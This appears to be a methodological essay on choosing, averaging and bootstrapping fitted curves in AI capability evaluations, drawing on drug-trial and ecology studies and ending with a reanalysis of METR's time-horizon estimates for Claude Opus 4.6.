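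Leaving out random AI models would be similarly misleading when the aim is to forecast. A curve can use results from March and May to estimate a result for April, but a forecast has results on only one side. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) recommends designing the left-out blocks around any structure in time, space or groups. For a trend over time, evaluators can fit each curve to the earlier AI models and score it on later ones. For a scaling curve, they can leave out the largest models.

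Each curve should be tested as far ahead as the planned forecast, since a curve can predict well one month ahead and badly at twelve. A plan to predict scores a year ahead should therefore leave out at least a year of releases. This leaves few scores to test against. With 15 AI models, of which at least ten are needed for each fit, there are only five one-step predictions, and fewer at longer distances. These results can rule out a curve that extrapolates very badly, but will seldom show which of two reasonable curves predicts better.

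### The dispute over leave-one-out selection

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, showed that leave-one-out scores can give surprisingly little support to a simple hypothesis that fits perfectly. One of their examples can be restated as an AI evaluation in which a model answers n two-option questions and gets exactly half right. One hypothesis fixes the model's chance of success at one half, while the other treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand.

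With ten questions, omitting a correct answer leaves four correct and five wrong, so the flexible candidate gives the omitted answer a probability of 5/11, while the simple one gives it 1/2. The probabilities are the same when a wrong answer is omitted. Across all n questions, the simple candidate's lead is n × log(1 + 1/n), which is 0.95 for ten questions and just under 1 for a thousand. The lead barely grows because the advantage on each question shrinks about as fast as the number of questions increases.

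Gronau and Wagenmakers converted the lead into a weight between 0 and 1. The simple candidate's weight is 0.72 after ten questions and can never exceed 0.731, however many are added. AIC gives the same limit in this example. Under some other starting assumptions, Gronau and Wagenmakers found that the simple candidate's weight fell as more data matched it perfectly.

Vehtari and colleagues replied that evaluators selecting a curve should consider the uncertainty in the score difference as well as the score itself, and should average or expand the candidates if there is no clear winner. They also argued that the true curve is rarely among the candidates, in which case a method that always becomes certain as data accumulate will become certain of a false curve. In the example, the flexible candidate ends up estimating a chance very close to one half, so it matters little in practice which candidate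 the analyst reports. Vehtari and colleagues considered other weaknesses more serious, including the difficulty of distinguishing candidates that perform similarly, which grows with the number of candidates.

In a *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers accepted that analysts should consider the uncertainty, but noted that it was zero in their examples, so considering it would have changed nothing. They rejected the argument about truth because calculating the relative plausibility of several candidates doesn't require one of them to be exactly right, any more than estimating a parameter does. They also said that psychologists mostly want to explain behaviour, so predicting well is only a means to that end.

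The right method therefore depends on the claim. Evaluators who want a time horizon or a forecast care about prediction, so Vehtari's reply largely answers the criticism for them. Leave-one-out scores can't strongly support the claim that extra tokens have no effect, or that progress is exactly exponential, however much data evaluators collect. BIC can, but only relative to the other candidate curves.

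### Intervals after selection

The usual interval doesn't account for the selection, so it tends to be too narrow. Hjort illustrates this with 100 simulated data sets, using AIC to choose between a simple distribution and a more general one when the true distribution differs slightly from the simple one. About half of the intervals were fine, and the rest were too short and in the wrong place.

Ignoring the selection step can make reported 95% intervals contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. For example, if evaluators use AIC to choose between a flat line and a sloping one, and the true slope equals one standard error of its estimate, AIC selects the flat line about 65% of the time. The evaluators then report a slope of exactly zero with no uncertainty. In the other 35% of cases, they report the sloping line's 95% interval, which usually contains the true slope. Overall, they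 report an interval containing the true slope only about 31% of the time. This is an extreme case because the evaluators want to estimate the slope, which is the term the flat line leaves out.

One way to fix this is to repeat the selection inside a bootstrap. The evaluators resample their own results at each dose with replacement, so some results appear several times and others not at all. They refit every candidate to this sample, apply the selection rule again, and record the selected curve's estimate. After many repetitions (Schorning and colleagues used 500 per simulated trial), the middle 95 percent of the estimates forms an interval that includes the variation caused by selection. Selecting once and bootstrapping only that curve would leave this variation out. If tasks come in families, the evaluators should resample whole families.

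In the lung-disease trial, AIC selected the Emax curve on the actual data but in only 30 percent of bootstrap samples. It selected the quadratic curve in 36 percent, the line in 26 percent and free values in 8 percent. Schorning and colleagues estimated that 50 mg had 91 percent of the effect of 100 mg, with a 95% interval from 50 to 164 percent. An ordinary Emax curve that levels off can only give a figure between 50 and 100 percent, so an interval from that curve alone would have ruled out 100 mg working less well than 50 mg.

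The bootstrap doesn't guarantee the stated coverage. It treats the estimated distance between the simpler curve and the truth as exact, and Hjort shows that intervals based on a similar substitution typically have the wrong coverage. His safer method calculates the limits for every plausible distance and keeps the widest. This gives at least the stated coverage, but the intervals can be very wide.

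The other repair is to select the curve on separate data. With 250 tasks, evaluators could use 100 to select the curve and the other 150 to estimate the target quantity, keeping each family of tasks on one side of the split. The interval would be about 29 percent wider than one based on all 250. Evaluators can often avoid this widening by selecting the curve on results from earlier AI models. But Kabaila and Mainzer found that coverage can still be poor if the selected curve is wrong.

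### When the scores are nearly equal

A rule that always takes the highest score can let a difference of 0.01 determine the result. According to the *Cross-validation FAQ*, selecting by cross-validation is relatively safe when there are not too many candidates and either plenty of data or a clear winner. The plan should define a clear winner and say what happens without one. For the token-budget evaluation, the rule might be:

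> We will score each curve by AIC, counting tasks as observations, and treat all curves within 2 points of the best score as tied. For each tied curve, we will calculate the smallest budget that reaches 25 percent. If the largest of these budgets is at most 1.5 times the smallest, we will report the tied curve that comes first in the candidate list. Otherwise, we will average the tied curves.

Both thresholds are judgements, and evaluators can test them in simulations before the runs. Evaluators who use cross-validation could replace the 2 points with two standard errors of the difference, or more when the data are sparse. When two nested candidates predict equally well, Vehtari and colleagues typically prefer the more complex one, because the simpler one can understate the uncertainty. Evaluators who agree can put the more complex curve first in the list. Evaluators should apply the whole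 rule, including the tie-breaking step, inside every bootstrap sample.

In the lung-disease trial, a two-point margin would have left four curves tied under AIC, since even the sigmoid Emax curve was 1.99 points behind the best-scoring curve. Under BIC, the line and the Emax curve would have tied.

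## Averaging over several curves

A plan that averages curves when their scores are nearly tied needs a rule for weighting them. The averaged estimate is the sum of each curve's estimate multiplied by its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Averaging over candidate curves is not an established method in AI evaluation, so most of the evidence about it comes from other fields, mainly drug trials and ecology.

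### Turning AIC and BIC into weights

The simplest rule uses the scores that evaluators have already calculated for selection. If S is a curve's AIC or BIC, with the highest score best, its weight is

w = exp(S/2) / (the total of exp(S/2) over all candidates)

With AIC, exp(S/2) is the curve's highest likelihood multiplied by e^(−k), where k is its number of parameters. So an extra parameter that doesn't improve the fit cuts exp(S/2) by about 63 percent.

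Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so evaluators can start by subtracting the best score from each one. In the lung-disease trial that Schorning and colleagues reanalysed, the Emax curve had the best AIC.

| Curve | AIC minus best AIC | exp(half the difference) | AIC weight | BIC weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.67 | 0.434 | 15% | 58% |
| Quadratic | −0.34 | 0.844 | 30% | 19% |
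| Emax | 0 | 1 | 36% | 22% |
| Sigmoid Emax | −1.99 | 0.370 | 13% | 1% |
| Free values | −3.70 | 0.157 | 6% | 0% |

The third column adds up to 2.80, and dividing each number in it by this total gives the AIC weights. The same steps give the BIC weights. If the software treats the lowest score as best, the formula becomes exp(−S/2) instead. The wrong sign would give 47 percent of the AIC weight to the free values, which have the worst score.

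BIC selects the straight line, but the Emax and quadratic curves together have 41 percent of the BIC weight, so averaging changes the BIC result substantially. It changes the AIC result much less, because the curves with most of the AIC weight fit the data in similar ways.

The Emax curve's AIC weight of 36 percent measures how close the curve seems to be to the truth compared with the other candidates, not the probability that it is true. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues note in *Model averaging in ecology* (2018) that AIC weights are by far the most common kind of model weight in ecology, although the reasoning behind them is not entirely clear.

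### Posterior probabilities and the width of the prior

BIC weights approximate posterior model probabilities, which are the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives to the curves after the results are in:

P(curve | results) = P(results | curve) × P(curve) / (the total of this product over all candidates)

P(curve) is the probability that the evaluators gave the curve beforehand. P(results | curve) is an average over the curve's possible parameter values, θ:

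P(results | curve) = ∫ P(results | θ, curve) × p(θ | curve) dθ

The last factor, p(θ | curve), is the prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value seemed before the data.

Steel (2022) makes the case for these weights in *Bayesian Model Averaging and some applications*. They give estimates with the smallest mean squared error and intervals that, on average, have at least their stated coverage. Both guarantees assume that the results arise from the candidate curves and priors the analyst wrote down.

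The weights can depend heavily on the width of the prior. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a parameter has a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10, and its estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. The prior is nearly flat over that range and would still be flat with a scale of 100 or 1,000, but widening it to those scales divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100, respectively.

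The same thing could happen with token budgets. Suppose the evaluators treat every half-way dose from 0 to 10 million tokens as equally plausible, and an Emax curve and a straight line end up with equal weights. Raising the upper limit to 100 million would barely change the fitted Emax curve, because the results place the half-way dose near 11,000 tokens. But the curve's weight would fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent, because nine-tenths of its prior probability would now be on half-way doses above 10 million, which fit the results very badly.

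Evaluators who use posterior probabilities should therefore fix the priors in the plan and show how the weights change with wider priors. Dormann and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to set the priors using part of the data and calculate the weights from the rest. BIC leaves the prior out of its formula, which makes it easier to use but can make it a poor approximation when evaluators have real prior knowledge about the parameters.

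Nearly all the posterior probability can also go to a false curve, as Vehtari and colleagues objected in the dispute over leave-one-out selection. Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve with a mean of 3.4 and compared eight candidates, identical except for their means, which ran from 1 to 8 in whole numbers. As the data accumulated, the weight on the candidate with a mean of 3 approached 100 percent.

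### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking when none of the candidates is likely to be true. Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined prediction do best on left-out results. The weights maximise

Σᵢ log( Σⱼ wⱼ × pⱼ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) )

where pⱼ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) is the probability that curve j gives to result i after being fitted to all the other results.

Suppose evaluators have 100 short tasks and 100 long ones. Curve A gives the left-out results a probability of 0.80 on each short task and 0.42 on each long task. Curve B gives probabilities of 0.40 and 0.80. Curve A's total log score is 4.9 higher. AIC-style weights, proportional to exp(total log score), give curve A 99 percent of the weight, although it predicts the long tasks badly. Stacking gives it 55 percent, because a nearly even mixture predicts both kinds of task reasonably well.

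The weight of 99 percent does not account for the uncertainty in the lead of 4.9, which has a standard error of about 9.5. Yao and colleagues suggest an alternative to stacking that accounts for this uncertainty and needs less computation. It gives the observations many sets of random weights, recalculates the curve weights for each set and averages the results. In the invented example, curve A would get a weight of about 70 percent.

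In the test with eight bell curves, stacking kept a combination of candidates and predicted new data better than weighting by posterior probability did, except in extremely small samples. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the candidate with a mean of 4, its posterior weight grew and the predictions weighted by posterior probability got worse, while the stacked predictions stayed the same apart from numerical noise. Evaluators who use stacking therefore don't have to worry much about listing two versions of the same curve.

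Stacking is unstable in very small samples. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores predicted performance on new data poorly with fewer than five observations per parameter. A four-parameter trend fitted to 15 AI models has fewer than four observations per parameter. Stacking is better suited to an evaluation with hundreds of tasks, again with whole families left out at a time.

### Bootstrap frequencies and equal weights

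Evaluators can also average the curves using the bootstrap that gives an interval after selection. Each curve's weight is the share of bootstrap samples in which it is selected. Schorning and colleagues take the median of the selected curves' estimates, which limits the influence of extreme estimates.

Bootstrap frequencies can differ from weights based on scores. In the lung-disease trial, the sigmoid Emax curve had 13 percent of the AIC weight, but AIC never selected it in the bootstrap samples. A curve can score close to the best in most samples and still have a frequency of zero. The frequencies were closer to the weights under BIC, which selected the line in 64 percent of the samples, the Emax curve in 19 percent and the quadratic in 17 percent.

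Equal weights would give each of the five curves 20 percent. These weights don't depend on the data, so noise can't distort them, and evaluators can write the numbers into the plan. But a curve that clearly doesn't fit has as much influence as one that does. Equal weights make the most sense when evaluators expect every curve to fit reasonably well. Equal weighting also provides a baseline for judging whether a more complicated rule is worthwhile.

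### How much averaging helped in simulated trials

Schorning and colleagues also compared selection with averaging in their 40 scenarios, which combined two sample sizes (150 and 250 patients), four sets of doses and five true curves. They simulated 1,000 trials for each scenario. The doses ran from 0 to 8, and the target was the dose with an effect of 1.3 over placebo. The trials were noisy, since individual patients' results had a standard deviation of 2.1 and the largest true effects were about 1.5 to 1.7.

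They measured the squared error of the estimated effects at the tested doses and of the estimated target dose, then divided each error by the smallest one that any single curve achieved in that scenario. A score of 1 means doing as well as an analyst who knew beforehand which curve would do best. The table shows average scores. The scores for the whole curve come from the design with doses of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

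| Method | Whole curve, no free values | Whole curve, with free values | Target dose, no free values | Target dose, with free values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC selection | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| BIC selection | 1.54 | 1.55 | 2.35 | 2.43 |
| AIC weights | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.54 | 1.55 |
| BIC weights | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| AIC bootstrap | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| BIC bootstrap | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.43 |

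When the candidates did not include free values, the AIC bootstrap reduced the error in the target dose by 24 percent compared with AIC selection, and AIC weights reduced it by 9 percent. The reductions for the whole curve were about 10 and 8 percent. In one scenario with an Emax curve and 250 patients, BIC selection scored 1.73 and BIC weights scored 1.48, so selection would have needed about 17 percent more patients to be as precise as the weights. Schorning and colleagues describe the benefit of averaging as typically small but consistent.

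The main exception was the AIC bootstrap with free values. Its error for the whole curve rose from 1.21 to 1.56, slightly above that of AIC selection, because AIC selected the free values too often. Its error for the target dose hardly changed. Evaluators who want a single budget could therefore keep free values in the list, but those who want success rates across all budgets should consider leaving them out or using BIC for the bootstrap. The simulated curves were all fairly smooth, and free values could be more useful if the true curve were irregular.

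The bootstrap also did worse than score-based weights when the true curve was a straight line, because it tends to favor more complex curves. The comparison for the target dose is less exact than it appears, because excluding estimates outside the tested range could remove different trials for different methods.

Aoki, Röshammar and colleagues (2017), in *Model selection and averaging of nonlinear mixed-effect models*, used more realistic data. They started with lung measurements from 324 asthma patients who had received a placebo or a dose with no detectable effect. They added simulated drug effects to create 1,200 trials and left another 300 without an effect. The task was to find the lowest dose that improved breathing by at least 0.1 litres.

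One dose-finding study tested four methods: ordinary selection, selection inside a bootstrap, averaging with one fixed set of weights, and averaging with new weights for every bootstrap sample. All four methods found the correct dose more often than the pairwise comparisons in the original trial plan. The two that repeated the selection or weighting in each bootstrap sample did best, and even beat an analysis that used the true formula.

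Aoki and colleagues also checked how accurately each method estimated the probability that a dose reached the target. With AIC, both of these bootstrap methods were accurate. Ordinary selection was clearly biased, and fixed weights reduced the bias without removing it. But when the analysts required 70 percent confidence before choosing a dose, averaging with new weights for each sample made fewer correct decisions than the other three methods. Aoki and colleagues therefore recommend selection inside a bootstrap.

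AIC again worked better than BIC. Aoki and colleagues suspect that BIC's penalty was wrong because it counted every measurement as an observation, although each patient had several.

*Comparison of methods for identifying the optimal treatment duration in randomized trials* (Dufault, Aldana and Phillips, 2025) uses MCP-Mod in simulated trials to find the shortest antibiotic treatment that cures 90 percent of tuberculosis patients. In the simulations, 8 weeks of treatment cured 85 percent of patients and 16 weeks cured 95 percent. The paper compares AIC selection with an average over 100 bootstrap samples, using 5,000 simulated trials for each of three true curves. For trials with 30 patients per duration, the table shows the median estimate in weeks and the range containing the middle half of the estimates.

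| True curve | True answer | Selection | Bootstrap average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 10.2 | 9.8 (8.3 to 11.6) | 10.3 (8.3 to 12.4) |
| Straight line in log-odds | 11.1 | 10.6 (8.5 to 12.2) | 11.1 (8.7 to 13.2) |
| Straight line | 12.0 | 11.1 (8.8 to 12.9) | 11.8 (8.5 to 13.7) |

Averaging removed most of the tendency to recommend too short a treatment, but it made the estimates more variable. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. An evaluator choosing a token budget for later safety tests may prefer the average, since tests with too small a budget could miss a capability. Dufault and colleagues also found that selecting one curve from a small sample sometimes meant relying on a badly wrong one, and that averaging reduced this risk.

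### Why the gains are limited

Dormann and colleagues explain when averaging can be expected to help. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance. Bias is error that would remain on average if researchers repeated the study, and variance measures how much the estimate would change from one repetition to the next. If two estimates have variances v₁ and v₂, their weighted average has the variance

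w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + 2w₁w₂ × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two estimates rise and fall together. If both variances equal v and the weights are equal, the formula becomes v(1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the estimates. Averaging halves the variance when the estimates are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 5 percent when their correlation is 0.9. Candidate curves fitted to the same results share noise, so their estimates are usually highly correlated inside the tested range. This probably explains why Schorning and colleagues found only small gains for the whole curve.

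Estimating the weights adds noise. Dormann and colleagues warn that the resulting average may do no better than one with equal weights, and sometimes does worse than a single curve. But estimated weights, unlike equal ones, can give a badly fitting curve almost no weight. Dormann and colleagues think estimated weights have some benefit beyond this filtering, but say this benefit needs more research.

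One review looked at 180 studies that used averaging, most of which reported smaller prediction errors than those of the individual statistical models. The review's own tests were less encouraging. One test simulated 70 observations, fitted 16 regressions and calculated weights in 19 ways, repeating this 100 times. Most of the averages predicted new data no better than the best nine individual regressions.

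The other test used 1,000 observations to fit six statistical models that predict where a species of eel lives in New Zealand, and another 500 to check them. Stacking and bootstrap frequencies put nearly all the weight on one or two of the six models and predicted less well than equal weights. The median of the six predictions did well in both tests.

Dormann and colleagues still recommend cross-validation or stacking over AIC for setting weights, because these methods are based directly on prediction error. The eel data don't support stacking very well, but one data set can't settle the question. The clinical simulations support AIC with a bootstrap, but they mostly tested smooth curves that were on the candidate list or close to a curve on it.

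For a short list of plausible curves, averaging seems to be an easy way to guard against selecting a poor one by chance, but it probably won't make estimates far more accurate. Reporting the equal-weight result beside the main one would show readers how much the weights matter. The plan should specify in advance which result is the main one, in case the two disagree.

### What to average

Evaluators should average only quantities that mean the same thing under every curve, a condition that Steel sets. Examples are the predicted success rate at 100,000 tokens and the smallest token budget that reaches a 25 percent success rate.

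The coefficients in the formulas usually don't meet this condition. The slope of a straight line is the gain per unit of dose at every dose, whereas the slope of an Emax curve changes with the dose. Dormann and colleagues cite a study of declining lapwing populations in which researchers averaged the coefficients of two competing models. A different cause had a strong effect in each model, but the averaged coefficients suggested that neither had any effect.

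The average also depends on the scale used. Suppose two equally weighted curves give target budgets of 30,000 and 300,000 tokens. Their ordinary average is 165,000, but averaging the logarithms gives about 95,000. Success rates of 50 and 90 percent average to 70 percent, but averaging their log-odds gives 75 percent. Evaluators could also average the predicted success rates at every budget and find where the combined curve reaches 25 percent, which generally gives another answer.

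An average of target budgets breaks down if one curve never reaches the target. The median of a bootstrap can handle this, because the evaluators can count "not reached" as larger than any tested budget. For the token-budget evaluation, the entry in the plan might read:

> We will draw 500 bootstrap samples of whole tasks. In each sample, we will fit every candidate curve, select one by AIC, and record the smallest budget at which the selected curve reaches 25 percent. If it does not reach 25 percent within a million tokens, we will record "not reached" and rank that result above every tested budget. We will report the median, how often AIC selected each curve, and each curve's estimate from the original data.

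### When an average misleads

An average with positive weights always lies between its lowest and highest estimates. If the true success rate is 60 percent and two curves predict 45 and 50, no positive weights can bring the average up to 60, and an equal average is further off than the better curve. If the curves predict 50 and 70, their errors cancel in an equal average. Adding more curves helps only if some of them are wrong in the other direction. Steel advises making the candidate set as broad as possible, since researchers can't learn about anything outside it.

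Combining whole probability distributions doesn't remove this limit. Yao and colleagues concede that a weighted mixture can't reproduce every possible true distribution, and Yoo (2018) repeats the point in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. In the bell-curve example, mixing the candidates with means of 3 and 4 can give the correct mean of 3.4, but the mixture is wider than the true distribution. Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that includes all the candidates as special cases, though this can take a lot of work.

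An average can also fall between two forecasts that can't both be right. Suppose one curve predicts that the next AI model will have a time horizon of 5 hours and another predicts 40. With equal weights, the average is 22.5 hours, which is unlikely under either curve. Dormann and colleagues describe a similar problem with climate models that all predicted large changes in rainfall but in different regions. The changes cancelled in the average, which gave the false impression that little would happen.

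In such cases, evaluators should report the separate forecasts with their weights. If a decision depends on whether the horizon exceeds 16 hours, they can average the curves' probabilities of exceeding it, much as Aoki and colleagues averaged the probability of reaching a target effect. The decision-maker can see from a result near 50 percent that the curves disagree, whereas a mean of 22.5 hours makes it look clear that the horizon exceeds 16 hours.

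Weights are least reliable when evaluators use them far outside the data. Suppose two curves fit 250 task results equally well but diverge beyond the longest task, and one has an extra parameter. AIC gives that curve 27 percent of the weight, and BIC gives it 6 percent. These weights come entirely from the penalties for the extra parameter, because the results contain no evidence about which curve is right beyond the longest task.

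*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that S-shaped curves and power laws with breaks did progressively worse on harder generalisations beyond familiar data, and failed badly on AI models with new architectures. The S-shaped curve predicted scores too high for a model with 150 million parameters and too low for one with a billion. In these settings, the weights given to such curves in an average would be no more trustworthy than the curves themselves.

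*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* aims to estimate the uncertainty in extrapolated scaling curves, which it notes earlier work had not done. The usual Bayesian methods struggle when scores rise and fall irregularly, so it uses a neural network and a prior designed for scaling data. This allows a much wider range of curve shapes than the short list of formulas, but the forecast still depends on which shapes the prior makes plausible.

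Evaluators who want to average forecasts can weight each curve by how well it predicted held-out results at the same distance ahead as the new forecast. When there are too few such results, equal weights are easier to defend, provided the evaluators also show every curve's forecast.

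## How curve choice changes METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is a good example of how much these choices matter, because other analysts can refit its published results and METR has tried many alternatives itself. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR released in March 2026, Alexander Barry refitted the same results with different curves, task lists and assumptions about task length. He concentrated on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, which had the longest horizon METR had measured at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes.

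### From task results to a horizon

The suite has 228 tasks, which take people between about a second and 30 hours. Of these, 66 are very short tasks from a set called SWAA, 157 come from a larger collection called HCAST, and 5 are long machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench. METR groups all the tasks into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks.

METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR says that using ordinary averages would make the measured lengths about 25 percent longer. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29 percent of the tasks had no usable human time, so METR relied on expert estimates for those.

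Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually eight in the data that Barry used, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a separate curve for each AI model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness. The software looks for the h and β that maximise

Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

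where the sum runs over tasks, S is the share of attempts that succeeded, and w is the task's weight. The weight is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, instead of 16. Dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10 percent.

The same two numbers give the horizon at any other success rate, h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is

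12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) = 12 × 0.099 ≈ 1.2 hours

These values are close to those for Claude Opus 4.6. If β were 1 and h stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours, so it depends heavily on the curve's steepness.

METR computes the interval with a three-level bootstrap, which redraws task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve every time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. It was so wide partly because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence about the limit of its ability.

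### Failures on very easy tasks

METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models sometimes fail them, and a few such failures can greatly affect the fit. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9 percent success on a group of easy tasks and the AI model succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts. The curve's average score per attempt is 0.9 × log 0.999 + 0.1 × log 0.001, or −0.69. A curve that predicted 50 percent would score the same, and one that predicted 98 percent would score better, at −0.41. The best-fitting curve therefore tends to be shallower than the other results would suggest.

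Barry tested this by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. These figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95, which gives the following predictions:

| Task length | Original fit | Fit without failures on short tasks |
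|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves cross at about 5.5 hours. Flattening a curve around that point lowers its predicted success rates for shorter tasks and raises them for longer ones, which shortens the 80 percent time horizon and lengthens the 50 percent horizon.

This change substantially cut the 50% horizon of only one AI model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.6. The original curve gives that model a 37 percent chance of success even on the longest tasks in the suite. Because the suite has no tasks on which the model would nearly always fail, the steepness of the curve depends heavily on the results for short tasks, and a handful of one-minute tasks can change an estimate about twelve-hour tasks.

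### Other curves for the same results

Barry tried about ten alternatives. One used METR's formula but gave every AI model the same slope. Another multiplied its predictions by 0.995, so that even the easiest task had a small chance of failure. A Cauchy curve approaches 0 and 100 percent much more slowly than METR's, and a Weibull curve treats failure at a task like death in a survival study. Two fits minimised squared errors, which greatly reduces the influence of predictions close to 0 or 100 percent. The rest, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assumed no formula.

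For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternative curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve (up to 35% shorter for recent AI models), and many gave a longer 80% horizon. The choice of curve generally mattered less for other AI models.

Barry then compared the curves by cross-validation, leaving out one family at a time. The common slope predicted the left-out results best on both scores he used. He took this to mean that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each AI model outweighs the benefit. Nguyen and Fithian later repeated the comparison with three ways of weighting the tasks and four scores, and the common slope scored best in 11 of the 12 combinations.

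A common slope also makes the estimate less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Once the slope is fixed, the best h is the one that satisfies

Σ w × (S − p) = 0

In other words, after weighting, the total number of successes the curve predicts has to equal the actual total. With equal weights, failing a one-minute task lowers the horizon by the same amount as failing a ten-hour task. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, fixed β at 0.7 and recovered METR's exponential trend from each AI model's overall accuracy, without using any information about which tasks the model had solved.

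A common slope can't show that one AI model is unusually reliable on short tasks or unusually good at long ones, so an evaluator who uses it to measure reliability assumes part of the answer. The case for using it to estimate a 50% horizon is still strong. The common slope gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30 percent below METR's figure. The cross-validation scores average over many AI models and task lengths, so they don't prove that the shorter figure is right for Opus 4.6.

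A spline, which is more flexible, beat the common slope when Nguyen and Fithian fitted one to all the AI models together, but not when Barry fitted one to each AI model separately. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fits were nearly identical for the strongest AI models, so the better fit doesn't resolve how long the longest horizons are.

METR had already said in January that a spline would be better in principle. It said it kept the simple curve because it wanted a method that people could easily understand and had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. A slower method would also have prolonged its full analysis, which involved about 300,000 separate fits.

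### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software maximised 10 times the log-likelihood minus β², instead of the formula above. Steeper curves have a larger β, so the β² penalty made every fitted curve a little too shallow.

Penalties like this can be useful when analysts have reason to expect values near the point the penalty favours. Here that point was a slope of zero, which would mean that task length has no effect on success. Barry thought it made more sense to pull each AI model's slope towards the average slope. When he tried this, predictions for left-out families kept improving as he strengthened the pull. In the limit, the pull gives all the models the common slope.

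The error lengthened the 50% horizons of strong AI models and shortened those of weak ones, with less effect on those in between. It shortened nearly all 80% horizons. As with failures on easy tasks, the curve flattened by turning around the middle of the results. This moved the 50% point away from that middle, toward longer tasks for strong AI models and shorter tasks for weak ones. AI models with horizons near the length of the suite's longest tasks also had few results on harder tasks to counteract the penalty.

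METR corrected the mistake by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but removes its practical effect. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 percent. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 17 percent lower than METR's first estimate of 14 hours 30 minutes. For earlier AI models, the 50% horizons changed less, but some 80% horizons changed by more than 20 percent.

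A 17 percent change is small compared with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. But unlike sampling noise, which can push an estimate either way, this error consistently exaggerated the gap between strong and weak AI models. Collecting more results of the same kind would not necessarily have revealed it. Evaluators can catch such mistakes by running the full analysis on simulated results and checking whether it recovers the slope used to generate them.

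### Which tasks are in the suite

Barry considers the choice of tasks a more important source of uncertainty than any analysis choice. METR's intervals already include some of this uncertainty because the bootstrap resamples the tasks. These intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

One of his tests shows that a small share of the tasks can change an estimate substantially. It leaves out the 34 of 228 tasks, including all five in RE-Bench, for which METR has published instructions and solutions. This is a reasonable precaution, since a developer might train AI models on these tasks despite METR's request not to. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent for most AI models, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

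Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of the five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the AI model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, which Claude Opus 4.6 seems to do particularly well. Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can move an AI model's horizon, and how noisy this makes the estimate. These tasks affected the horizon more than any of his alternative curves did.

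An earlier case shows the opposite effect. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, an area in which Anthropic may have been reluctant to train its models. The original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' horizons moved through in 2025.

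METR has since added tasks to the suite. The current version, released in January (METR, 2026), has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. Even so, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new version as nearly saturated.

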